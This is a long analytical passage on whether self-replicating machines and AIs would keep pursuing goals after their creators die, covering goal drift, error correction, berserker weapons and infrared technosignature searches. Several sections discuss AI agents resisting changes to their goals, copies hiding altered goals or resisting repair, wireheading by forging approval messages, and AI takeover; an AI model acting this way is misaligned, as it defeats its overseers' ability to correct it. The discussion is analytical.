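He tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten computer searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. Only the right-hand end received the full score, so the agent would still go there.

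De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It could also fail for the settler fleet, because it matches things by their behaviour. If the old model represented settlers only by lit windows and traffic, robots that produced both might count as settlers, and the fleet could fill its towns with imitations. A more detailed model that included births, ageing and genes would be more likely to pick out people grown from the genomes.

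The article *Ontological crisis* describes several possible outcomes for an AI with general intelligence. It might keep using its old goals, which could be dangerous, or reconsider what it wants. It might also lose all ability to understand the world, which would make it harmless. An AI in that state couldn't run a mine or steer a spacecraft, so its expansion would stall.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the AI's sensors receive, since that stays the same when its model of the world changes. A fleet whose goal was to receive messages of approval from home could still apply that goal after its model changed. But after the extinction there would be no more messages, and the fleet could satisfy its goal by forging them. De Blanc rejects sensor-based goals partly because they risk this kind of wireheading.

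### Whether machines stop when nobody needs them

If the machines were only tools, the physical death of their creators might be enough to stop them. In the preprint *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) argues that intelligent species tend to die out because they have too few children. In his model, if women average 1.35 children each in the long run, the human population falls to about ten million by 2550 and 10,000 by 3000. If they average 0.6, it falls to 10,000 by 2434.

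Dougan accepts that machines will do more of the work as a species' population shrinks, so he asks why we don't see machines colonising the Galaxy. He answers that machines don't become conscious but remain tools, so they stop operating when the last member of the species dies and nobody needs them. He also takes the lack of visible colonisation as a sign that machines will not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them spreading.

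Dougan assumes that low birth rates will continue everywhere for centuries. A community of 10,000 people that grew by 1% a year would number about 200 million after a thousand years, so a single exception could prevent the extinction he forecasts. He thinks people would object to artificial ways of raising the population, but a group that wanted large families wouldn't need them.

The claim about machines has a different problem, which is that a machine doesn't stop working just because nobody needs it. A solar-powered street lamp in an abandoned village still comes on at dusk until a part fails and nobody replaces it. Machines that can repair themselves don't have that limit, and with a standing order they don't need a user to tell them what to do next.

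Spreading doesn't obviously require consciousness either. Bacteria and dandelions spread without being conscious, as far as anyone can tell. A probe needs much more flexible control than a dandelion, because it has to deal with unfamiliar planets and faults that its designers didn't foresee. If any machine capable of this would have to be conscious, as some people may think, then unconscious machines would fail to spread because they lacked the ability, and Dougan would need to show that machines can never become capable enough.

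His argument would be stronger if it were about dependence on people. Tools stop if they need people to supply parts or give instructions, whether or not the tools are conscious. But a slow decline in population gives a species the time and the motive to remove that dependence. Dougan's main forecast leaves humanity almost a thousand years, far longer than even Lee's median estimate of 50 years for self-sufficient AI. A shrinking species would want machines that could mine, farm and make repairs without help. It could also decide what the machines should do after the last person died, and might well ask them to preserve its history or settle other worlds.

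The empty sky is therefore very weak evidence about whether machines are conscious. Suppose there are equally likely to be no other civilisations or ten, and machines are equally likely to be conscious everywhere or nowhere. Suppose also that conscious machines always spread visibly, while unconscious ones do so half the time. Seeing nothing should then lower the probability we give to machines being conscious from 50% to about 49.98%. Ten civilisations would almost certainly have produced something visible in either case, so the better explanation for seeing nothing is that there are no other civilisations.

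### Weapons that outlast both sides

In Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* stories, published from 1963 to 2005, a species that is now extinct built war machines to destroy its enemies. The machines outlasted both sides and go on killing every living thing they find. Writers on the Fermi paradox borrowed the name for the idea that we detect no other civilisations in the Galaxy because machines like these have destroyed them.

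In a 1983 review of explanations for why we have not heard from other civilisations, David Brin judged that killer machines fitted all the facts. Most explanations fail if a single civilisation is an exception, but this one needs only one civilisation to build the machines, which could then kill the others soon after they discovered radio. If each of a thousand civilisations had an independent 1% chance of building them, the chance that at least one did would be over 99.99%.

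Whether the weapons would keep going depends on whom they are ordered to attack. If the target is one enemy species, they are finished once it is extinct, although they might go on searching for survivors. If the order is to protect the creators, it has no purpose once there is nobody to protect. The most dangerous order is to attack anyone who can't give the right password. Once both sides are dead, nobody knows the password or can call off the attack. The weapons would even kill their creators' descendants if another machine revived those descendants without the password.

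Landmines have no consciousness or intelligence, yet they kill people decades after a war has ended. But they stay where they are, and a weapon would have to copy itself and travel to silence a galaxy. Its builders might be reluctant to give it those abilities because it could come back and attack them. Bailey's AI, which travels through space destroying its biological competitors, would need the same abilities.

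The main evidence against berserkers is that we are still here, even though oxygen in the atmosphere has long made Earth's life detectable. Armstrong and Sandberg argued in 2013 that even slowly replicating berserkers would very probably have found and destroyed humanity by now.

Berserkers that attack only after detecting radio signals are harder to rule out. If humans have been sending detectable signals for about a hundred years, a weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed could have detected them and reached us by now only if it started within about nine light years. The lack of an attack so far is therefore evidence against there being berserkers in every star system, but not against a few scattered bases. But if the bases are that far apart, a civilisation might have centuries after its first broadcasts to launch its own probes, which the weapons would then have to catch.

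The settler fleet could do similar damage even without enemies. Making a planet habitable for one species may mean replacing the air that the planet's native life depends on. If the order didn't exclude inhabited planets, the fleet could wipe out the life on one planet after another to make room for settlers who would never arrive.

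## Whether goals would survive copying over millions of years

Even if the settler fleet leaves home with clear orders, the machines that reach the far side of the Galaxy will be copies of copies. If each hop between stars covers 10 light years, a lineage needs about 10,000 generations to travel 100,000 light years. Small changes along the way could leave the last machines with a different goal from the one their creators chose, or unable to continue.

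| What changes | Example | Whether the machines keep spreading | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machinery wears out or gets worse | Inaccurate tools make even less accurate tools | No, once copying fails | Measurement and quality checks |
| The purpose changes, but copying still works | A copy loses its limit on growth | Usually | Error correction |
| The machines revise their own goal | They drop a clause about creators who are long dead | It depends on the new goal | Only the machines' own caution |

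### Why a machine would protect its goal

Like the chess-playing AI, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to resist changes to its goal, and the same reasoning applies to its copies. A probe's successor will act for thousands of years, and it will usually serve the probe's goal best if it shares that goal. The probe should therefore check each copy before launching it.

However, if an error gives a copy a new goal, the copy has as much reason to defend that goal as its parent had to defend the old one, and it might hide the change or resist repair. The best time to check the copy is therefore before the parent switches it on.

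A digital probe can easily check its successor for copying errors by comparing their programs bit by bit, whereas no animal can read through its offspring's genes and correct the mistakes.

### Copying a billion bits 10,000 times

Suppose the goal takes up 10⁹ bits, or about 125 megabytes, and each bit has a 10⁻¹² chance of flipping per generation, including the time in flight. That gives an average of 0.001 errors per generation, or about ten over 10,000 generations. These errors might have no effect, but even one could alter an important instruction.

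Suppose each probe carries three copies of the file and, at every generation, sets each bit to the value that at least two copies share. A bit then comes out wrong only if it flips in two copies in the same generation. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is 3 × (10⁻¹²)², or 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Multiplying by 10⁹ bits and 10,000 generations gives an expected 3 × 10⁻¹¹ errors, instead of the ten expected with a single copy.

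With more copies, the same method works for much worse memory.

| Chance of a bit flipping per generation | Expected errors after 10,000 generations, one copy | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻²² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 million | 30 | 10⁻⁴ |

These figures follow a single lineage from one side of the Galaxy to the other. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) estimates that exploring the whole Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star. At the lowest error rate, that many replications would produce about 100 million errors without the vote. With the vote, the expected number is 0.0003, so probably no copy would have a wrong bit.

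If the goal is spread throughout the machine's mind, as it may be in a neural network, rather than stored in a separate file, the probe can copy the whole mind. For a mind of 10¹³ bits, the expected number of errors along one lineage is still only 3 × 10⁻⁷.

The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent, but some faults would affect several copies at once. A burst of radiation could damage all three copies if they sit side by side, and a flaw in the memory's design could flip the same bits in each. Extra copies won't help if the same fault affects them too. The newsletter Science Frontiers, summarising letters that *Physics Today* printed in 1982, mentions the worry that space radiation might change such machines' objectives. If a fault that corrupts at least two copies in the same way has a one in a million chance of happening in each generation, the chance of at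 least one such fault over 10,000 generations is about 1%, hundreds of millions of times the figure for independent errors.

The calculation also assumes that the checking program is intact, but that program is a file too, and a damaged checker could approve a damaged goal. If a checker silently fails in one replication out of ten billion, it will fail about ten times while the probes fill the Galaxy. Each failure could start a lineage whose errors build up uncorrected. Designers could make this less likely by having several different checkers inspect one another and by preventing a copy from starting unless they all agree.

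### How long a goal could be locked in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could hold many different goals fixed for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Two years earlier, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky identified this kind of stability as one of the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no in-depth technical report behind it.

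*AGI and Lock-in* argues that error correction can fix small faults in stored information, and that keeping copies in many distant places protects it against disasters such as a meteor hitting a computer. An institution could also store whole minds along with its rules. Future machines could then start up a stored mind and ask what it thinks of a new technology, which we can't do with the people who wrote the Bible.

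Perfect storage doesn't stop a machine from changing as it learns. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the institution regularly reset its AIs to an earlier state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If an argument kept causing trouble, the institution could refuse to consider it, or even stop all progress in philosophy.

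The third part of their argument is that a dominant institution with enough loyal AIs could stop anyone from overthrowing it, except perhaps an alien civilisation. They think the arguments about storage and outside threats are solid, but are less sure that AIs can acquire the intended goals and keep them. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

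They claim only that this is possible for someone willing to devote the resources to it, and they don't address whether such institutions could exist after an AI takeover. An AI that had killed its creators could use the same methods, provided it knew what its goal was. But its goal might be a loose collection of habits from training, with no clear original version to preserve.

Interstellar travel makes some of these methods harder and others easier. A lone probe in an empty system has no supervisors nearby. But software weighs almost nothing, so the probe could carry several sealed copies of the original mind and consult them before each round of copying. It could also avoid new ideas altogether, because it already has a design that works.

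### Errors that a perfect program cannot prevent

A probe's hardware can become less accurate even if its software is checked. Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, proposes that probes fail because small errors in their machinery build up over generations. Ceres is the largest object in the asteroid belt, where a probe could find plenty of material, but NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of one on Ceres.

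Kowald, who works at an institute for ageing research, takes the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level. Below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes makes worse ones until the cell can no longer produce working proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. The same could happen to probes whose cutting and welding tools make the next generation's tools, even if their software is copied perfectly.

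In what he calls a toy model, a probe of generation n has quality S = qⁿ, where q is the share of quality that survives each round of copying. Building the next probe takes time k/(S − 0.1), where k sets the overall speed, so copying slows as quality falls and stops when S reaches 0.1. If each generation loses 5% of its quality, stars are five light years apart and probes travel at 1% of light speed, the expansion takes 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and 114,000 to cover the next 100. It can never get beyond 225 light years.

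The result depends heavily on the 5% loss. If the loss is 1%, the limit is about 1,150 light years. If it is 0.01%, the probes could cross the Galaxy in about 63 million years under the same formulas, less than 1% of the Galaxy's age. The model also assumes that quality can never recover. Ellery replies that probes could keep their accuracy through precise measurement and calibration. For example, a probe can measure lengths with light of a known wavelength instead of an inherited ruler, and throw away any part that is the wrong size.

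Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid the catastrophe, as living cells do, but argues mainly that nobody would want to build one that did. Higher accuracy means more checks, more rejected parts and slower copying. Even creators who had abolished ageing would live only a few thousand years, so they would care most about results from nearby stars. They would choose a fast, slightly inaccurate design and accept that its descendants would eventually fail.

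This could explain why many short-lived species never send a probe across the Galaxy, but it would take only one patient species to send one. The argument is also weaker once the creators are dead, because an AI that then designs its own probes has no natural lifespan and needn't share their impatience. Kowald's argument applies best to probes that the creators had already launched, since only the machines at home could still send these a better design.

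Materials may also decay during the journey. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) asks whether any material could survive more than 10,000 years in transit. The author, a practising metallurgist, suspects that ageing and gaps in the production process limit probes more than the laws of physics do. The expansion could continue even if ageing destroyed most probes, as long as the survivors copied themselves fast enough to replace the rest. But if a vital part always fails after 5,000 years, launching more probes on 10,000-year flights won't help.

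### Runaway copies and predators

A copying error may leave a probe working but change what it does. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued against Tipler that this risk would stop any cautious civilisation from building self-replicating probes. A mutant might attack its makers' home, or lose its limit on reproduction and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into copies of itself. According to Ellery, they calculated that the probes would number about 10⁴⁷ within 150 generations and then start consuming one another.

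Tipler had already answered this in the paper they were criticising. As Wiley describes it, engineers could build the restrictions so deeply into a probe that no mutant would work. A checksum might be enough. This is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does. A new probe could calculate its own checksum and start only if the value was correct.

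Wiley also compares runaway probes to cancer. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, around 100,000 times the number of replications needed to explore the Galaxy, yet many people never get a malignant tumour. He concludes that the risk of one runaway lineage of probes in the whole Galaxy should be about 100,000 times lower than one person's risk of cancer, even before allowing for good engineering. This assumes that a probe is no more likely to go wrong than a cell. Neighbouring cells and the immune system can also stop a faulty cell early, while a faulty probe could be light years from any other machine.

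Ellery suggests limiting the number of generations, much as many human cells can divide only a certain number of times. But with hops of 10 light years, a limit of 50 generations would also end the expansion after 500 light years. Ivliev's estimate of 10,000 target systems within 100 light years implies about 1.25 million within 500. If each replication had a one in ten million chance of disabling the generation counter and doing no other damage, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one lineage escaped the limit. Unless something else stopped it, that lineage could fill the Galaxy.

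Mutant probes that attacked others might slow the expansion. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) describes mutants that abandon exploration and prey on normal probes. Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* reports Duncan Forgan's suggestion that such predation may be why we don't see any probes.

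The standard way to study such a contest is the Lotka–Volterra model, which biologists use for predators and prey. If x is the number of normal probes and y the number of predators, then

dx/dt = ax − bxy and dy/dt = cxy − dy.

Normal probes multiply at rate a, and predators die off at rate d when they have nothing to eat. The terms with xy represent meetings, which destroy normal probes and help predators multiply. When predators become numerous, prey runs short and the predators start to die off, which lets the prey recover. For small swings in population, a full cycle takes 2π/√(ad). If 1/a is 500 years and 1/d is 2,000 years, a cycle lasts about 6,300 years.

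Ellery uses this result to argue that predators would make the number of probes rise and fall without wiping them out. But the equations allow a population to fall to a thousandth of a probe and still recover, which a real population can't do. Predators could therefore exterminate the probes in one star system, though more probes might later arrive from elsewhere.

Wiley objects that the predators couldn't catch most of their prey. The original probes spread outwards in all directions as fast as they can, and predators that appear to the east of the home star won't catch the probes heading west before those probes reach the edge of the Galaxy. The predators can only protect the region behind them, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. To confine the whole expansion, predators would have to appear on every side fairly early. Even then, probes from different civilisations might together cover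 the Galaxy.

Predatory probes that could surround an expanding fleet would also have to copy themselves and travel between stars, so they might stop the original probes but end up spreading in their place. If they could get energy and materials only from other probes, however, they would run out once they had consumed them all.

### Learning and distance

A machine's goal may also change through experience, even if its memory works perfectly. Evidence from today's AI is limited. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested AI agents by giving them a goal in their opening instructions and then pressuring them towards a competing one. The best agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, in the hardest test. All the models drifted to some extent, partly because they became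 more inclined to follow patterns in the text as it grew longer.

These agents could not compare themselves with a protected original, and none of them built a successor. Their goal was a passage of text competing with a growing amount of other text, so restarting them with the same instructions would have removed the drift. The experiment gives a reason to reset machines often, but we can't use it to estimate how fast a lineage of engineered probes would change.

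Distance could make drift harder to correct. On one view, an AI spread across the Galaxy can't stay uniform because messages between its parts take too long. Each branch also has to adapt to local energy sources and materials, so the branches diverge and natural selection can start to act on them. If so, Rees and Livio were wrong to think that machines would escape natural selection.

A message between probes on opposite edges of the Galaxy takes about 100,000 years. If the probes travel at 1% of light speed in 10-light-year hops, they could produce up to 100 more generations before a warning arrived. By then, a branch whose goals had started to drift might no longer accept corrections.

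But the branches don't have to communicate to keep the same goal. Two probes could each carry a perfect copy of the order to prepare worlds for settlers, while one learned to mine ice and the other to mine iron. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that they could also carry an agreed procedure for settling any differences when they met. Signal delay therefore guarantees that the machines will know different things, but their goals would diverge only if learning could alter those goals and local checks failed to catch the change.

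### Machines that revise their goals on purpose

Error correction can't stop a machine from deliberately changing its goal. The machine can write a new file, calculate a new checksum and pass both to its successors, whose checks will then protect the revised version.

An agent might change its own goal despite its reasons for keeping it. Bostrom suggested that an agent could simplify its goal if storing and processing some part took more resources than that part was likely to be worth. After an extinction, the rules for dealing with living creators might be such a part. If the settler fleet judged that it would almost certainly never meet a settler, it might drop those rules and keep the order to build. An AI could also revise its goal as part of a bargain with another AI, or because it no longer understood what the original meant.

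Machines might revise their goals after thinking carefully about what is worth doing. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that institutions willing to think hard about philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever goals they started with. If thoughtful machines everywhere concluded that they should stop expanding, they would all stall for the same reason. But they could just as easily all conclude that they should expand. If they reached different conclusions, some would probably keep expanding.

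### What selection would leave

Suppose each probe builds two copies. In every generation, 1% of the copies stop reproducing for good, and another 1% keep reproducing but no longer serve the creators. While there are still empty systems to settle, the number of reproducing probes nearly doubles each generation, growing by a factor of 1.98. But the share of them that still serves the creators falls to 36% after 100 generations and to about four in 100,000 after 1,000.

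A change that stops a probe from reproducing ends with that probe, but a probe whose goals no longer include its creators can pass its new goals on to all its descendants. Even if both changes are equally common, only the second can spread.

Serving the creators can also put a lineage at a disadvantage. Suppose a settler probe spends 1,000 years on each flight, 500 years copying itself and 500 years building towns before its copies leave. A mutant that skips building towns would take 1,500 years per star instead of 2,000. If it appears 1,000 light years behind the frontier and its descendants can refuel along the way, they would catch up with the frontier in about 600,000 years and then reach the empty systems first.

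Selection acts only on differences that copies can inherit. If the error correction works as well as the earlier calculation suggests, the settler probes may have no such differences that affect their goal, and selection can't remove a goal that every probe shares. Lineages whose error checker has failed are the most likely to evolve, since they produce new variations much faster. Most of those variations would probably be harmful, but a few might help a probe spread.

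Changes in goals can also restart an expansion that has stopped. In 1998, Geoffrey Landis proposed a model in which some colonies send out new ones and others never do. If too few want to expand, those that don't eventually surround the rest, and the expansion ends. Wiley ran a version in which each colony had six neighbouring sites and a one in three chance of wanting to expand. The expansion stopped, as Landis predicted. When Wiley gave colonies a 1% chance of changing their minds at each step, some on the edge started expanding again. He found that any chance above zero would eventually let the colonies fill the whole space.

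Broken machines can't restart in this way, but working machines that have chosen to stay at home might. If 1,000 dormant bases each had a one in ten million chance per year of resuming expansion, one would do so about every 10,000 years. The stall would be permanent only if the bases broke down or kept their goal almost perfectly. Error correction that could preserve the creators' goal as machines spread across the Galaxy could also preserve a goal of staying at home.

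## What surviving or stalled machines would leave for us to see

Machines would leave different technosignatures, or observable traces of technology, depending on whether they keep expanding, stay at home or stop for good. Expansion is loud if it is visible across interstellar distances and quiet if it is too faint to be seen that far away. Astronomers have searched much harder for loud expansion, so their failure to find anything is much stronger evidence against it than against quieter outcomes.

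### Why captured starlight comes back as heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star to collect the light. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, notes that Dyson was thinking of a swarm of collectors in orbit. People often picture a "Dyson sphere" as a solid shell instead.

Nearly all the energy a swarm collects ends up as heat, whether it is used for computing, mining or anything else. The swarm has to radiate this heat as fast as it collects light, or it will warm up until it fails. A complete swarm around the Sun, 1.7 times as far out as the Earth, would settle at about 300 kelvin, or 27°C. It would glow most brightly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, roughly 20 times the wavelength at which sunlight is brightest. From far away, the Sun would almost disappear in visible light and become very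 bright in the infrared.

Astronomers write the energy balance as

α + ε = γ + ν′,

where each term is a fraction of the star's light. The swarm captures α from the star and gets ε from other sources, such as nuclear fusion. It gives off γ as waste heat and ν′ in other forms, such as radio beams. Searches usually take ε and ν′ to be negligible, so the waste heat equals the captured light. A swarm that captures a quarter of its star's light therefore dims the star by a quarter and gives off the same amount of energy as infrared.

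Dust causes many of the false alarms, because it also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared.

### Searches of whole galaxies

If machines put swarms around most of the stars in a galaxy, the galaxy would give off less starlight and more infrared. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for this change in about 100,000 galaxies, using data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky in the infrared. The only earlier search in a refereed journal had covered 163. They found no galaxy that could be turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half of their starlight into heat, but they presumed that these were unusual, natural galaxies forming many new stars.

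The limits are conservative because the calculation modelled each galaxy as old stars plus waste heat, with no dust. They are much looser for machines that generate their own power and block no starlight. Such machines could use up to 5.7 times the energy their galaxy's stars emit and still stay within the 85% limit.

If none of N galaxies shows a trace, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of all such galaxies have one. For 100,000 galaxies, that is at most about one in 33,000. Suppose each galaxy has produced 1,000 civilisations that reached the AI stage early enough for their machines to fill it by now. Then each civilisation had at most about a one in 33 million chance of leaving machines that still capture more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight.

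Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, tried to set a tighter limit using 19,617 nearby galaxies. They calculated the maximum waste heat from each galaxy by assuming that all its infrared light at 12 or 22 micrometres came from machines. They concluded that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be turning 21% or more of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at 300 kelvin.

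That conclusion is too strong. The 0.016% is three divided by the roughly 18,600 galaxies whose maximum falls below the 21% level. But a galaxy with that much waste heat would have a maximum above the level, so it could not be one of the 18,600. The other thousand or so galaxies, about 5% of the sample, are bright enough in the infrared to contain such swarms. Most are probably dusty, as Huang and colleagues suggest, but without evidence for that, the limit is about 5%.

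Astronomers can separate dust from machines by looking at the rest of a galaxy's light. Dust that glows in the infrared also reddens visible light, whereas machines' waste heat needn't. In a later paper in the *Ĝ Infrared Search* series, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black holes of 129 galaxies together, using 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. Adding a Dyson swarm didn't improve the model of any galaxy enough to justify including one.

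They tested the method by adding the effects of imaginary swarms to the data. In galaxies that have mostly stopped forming stars, they could detect swarms that captured 4 to 5% of the light. They concluded that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. This method can detect much fainter swarms than the earlier searches could, but the sample is far smaller, so it can't yet show that swarms are very rare.

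All three searches could miss colder machines. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that builders short of construction material would let their swarms run warm, while builders trying to make their energy last over cosmic time would run them much colder. The colder swarms would give off their waste heat at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and microwaves. They would also take far more material, since a surface at 30 kelvin needs 10,000 times the area to radiate as much heat as one at 300 kelvin. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by Brian Lacki for galaxies hidden completely behind very cold screens. It found none among about three million galaxies, but it couldn't detect machines that enclosed only some of a galaxy's stars.

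The searches therefore rule out machines that now capture nearly all the starlight in any of about 100,000 galaxies and give it off as warm infrared. They also make it unlikely that machines capturing a quarter of the light are common. They don't rule out galaxies full of machines that capture much less. If every one of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars had an industry using 20 trillion watts, as much as humanity uses now, together they would use about two ten-trillionths of the Galaxy's starlight. Even the most sensitive of these methods could detect them only if they gave off over 200 billion times as much waste heat.

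Machines could reach that stage long before they could enclose a star. Griffith and colleagues point out that humanity's most distant probes have covered about one part in a few thousand of the distance to the nearest star, while its solar panels cover only about one part in 10¹⁷ of the area needed to surround the Sun. Loud expansion therefore requires machines that can travel and whose goals need enormous amounts of energy, such as playing as much chess as possible rather than keeping a few dozen backups.

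### The Hephaistos candidates

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for swarms around individual stars in our Galaxy. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024, *Project Hephaistos*) started with about five million stars within 1,000 light years. About 320,000 had usable WISE measurements at both 12 and 22 micrometres. The team compared these with 220,745 models of stars inside partial Dyson spheres, then removed poor matches, stars in dusty clouds and stars with doubtful images. Seven candidates remained, all M dwarfs (small, dim, red stars). The models covered only swarms that capture at least 10% of the star's light and have temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvin.

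Discs of dust can produce a similar infrared glow, especially around young stars. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven stars and three similar ones. All had normal masses and sizes for M dwarfs, and those with spectra showed no clear signs of youth. The study left the extra infrared light unexplained.

The infrared light could instead have come from something behind the stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) compared the stars' positions with those of the infrared sources and searched older images for nearby objects. It found strong evidence of background objects for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. D and I showed no obvious sign of one.

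Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, then observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. A distant galaxy appeared about one arcsecond from each star, and these galaxies produced the extra infrared light. WISE had blended each star with the galaxy behind it because its 12-micrometre images blur together everything within about six arcseconds. A swarm would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across. D was one of the two stars that had passed the archival check, so that check doesn't rule out a background galaxy.

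Zackrisson and colleagues say that faint, dusty galaxies behind the stars could explain all seven original candidates. Suazo and colleagues had estimated that a suitable galaxy lies close behind about one star in 80,000. They applied this rate to roughly 200,000 stars with infrared detections, which gives two or three coincidences. But some stars may have had a detection only because of the galaxy behind them, and applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think neither number is realistic, because many of those galaxies would have failed other tests.

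*An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) reports another unexplained source, close to the star and present in every usable WISE exposure. Warm dust could explain it, but so could another hidden galaxy, because WISE can't separate the star from something almost directly behind it.

None of these candidates is good evidence of machines, but the searches are also far from ruling machines out. An earlier Hephaistos paper, from 2022, used data on more than 100 million stars to set upper limits on how common partial Dyson spheres are. In the best case, the limit was about one star in 100,000. If that limit applied throughout the Milky Way, the galaxy could still contain a million partial Dyson spheres.

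### Quiet expansion and the search for artefacts

Ivliev expects successful machines to expand quietly. They would send small probes that were dormant most of the time and looked after themselves, so they wouldn't need powerful signals from home. They would choose a few useful systems and avoid disturbing planets with life. The traces might include small, inactive artefacts in the Solar System, signs of mining, strange lights on the night sides of other planets, unnatural patterns of dust around stars, and short radio signals that don't repeat. Machines hiding from rivals would be even harder to find.

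The Moon is the easiest place to look, because it has no weather and NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed it in detail. Ivliev cites a proposal by Paul Davies and Robert Wagner to search these photographs for alien technology. In the sharpest images, each pixel is about half a metre across on the ground, so a 10-kilogram probe might fill one pixel. Covering the whole Moon at that scale takes about 150 trillion pixels. A person checking a million pixels every second would need almost five years. Software can work faster, but it must distinguish a probe from a boulder.

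A mine would be easier to see. By NASA's 1982 figures, a factory would have to dig up about 4,500 tons of lunar soil to make a 100-ton copy of itself. That would leave a pit roughly 30 metres across and four metres deep, which would be 60 pixels wide in the sharpest images. The pit might look much like a small crater, though, and impacts would probably wear it away over hundreds of millions of years.

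Astronomers have barely begun to search the asteroids. They know of more than a million, but spacecraft have photographed only a couple of dozen up close. Kowald asked why there was no probe on Ceres, but even there, each pixel in the Dawn spacecraft's global map is about 35 metres across. The map could show a large mine, but not a probe the size of a car.

Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes searched for objects at stable points near the Moon's orbit in the early 1980s and found none. A large modern telescope could detect an object a metre wide there. By a rough calculation, an object that size in the asteroid belt would be tens of thousands of times too faint for today's wide surveys to detect.

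The lack of any known artefact can't be very informative when searches are this incomplete. Ivliev argues that it is informative whether machines expand loudly or quietly, but he also calls artefact searches "underdeveloped". Suppose there is a 50% chance that one small probe is somewhere in the Solar System, and that our searches had a 1% chance of finding it if it is there. Finding nothing should lower the 50% only to about 49.7%. If the searches had a 90% chance, it would fall to about 9%.

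Ivliev makes two claims that we could test separately. He thinks no old civilisation able to reach us ever built industry that could maintain itself off its home planet. An ancient alien probe on the Moon would be strong evidence against that. He also thinks machines that expand will do so quietly. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms would count against this second claim.

Failing to find anything can't refute either claim. Ivliev expects few artefacts or none, and he says a thorough search that found nothing would support his view that civilisations rarely get that far. That is reasonable, but such a result wouldn't show whether those that did get that far would be quiet. To make that claim easier to test, he would have to say how many probes a typical expansion leaves in a system like ours, and how large they are. His estimate of one probe per target system is a start, but a single dormant 10-kilogram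 probe could go unnoticed for centuries.

### Machines that stay at home

Machines that never leave their home system could still be the most common kind of technology. In 2022 the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues argued that technology may outnumber the life that produced it, because it can outlast its creators, work in places where nothing could live, and spread from one inhabited planet to many other systems. Korn and colleagues cite that paper for the point that technology can be detected from much further away than life.

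If they are right, estimates based on human history could badly underestimate L, the term in the Drake equation for how long a civilisation stays detectable. L is an average, so a few very long lifetimes can outweigh many short ones. Garrett's assumptions imply that a new civilisation appears every 100 years, and that about two exist at any one time if each lasts 200 years.

If 1% of them leave machines that run at home for 100 million years, the average lifetime rises from 200 years to about a million. The Galaxy would then contain about 10,000 sets of machines as well as the two living civilisations, so almost all its technology would have been made by extinct species.

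These machines might not outnumber inhabited planets, since life could exist on a million planets without ever building anything. But if each of the 10,000 sets of machines spread to 1,000 systems, they would occupy ten million systems.

If 10,000 sets of machines never spread, only one star in ten million would have a set. The Hephaistos sample of five million stars would contain half a set on average. Even if every set had built a large Dyson swarm, there would be about a 60% chance that the sample contained none. The search would also miss any machines in the sample that used only as much energy as humanity does.

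Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, questions whether unattended technology would last this long. He points out that a society that built self-repairing transmitters could also repair itself, and asks why the transmitters should survive if the society did not. This comparison is more convincing if the society died in a war that also destroyed its factories than if it died in a plague that left them intact.

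### What an untended swarm turns into

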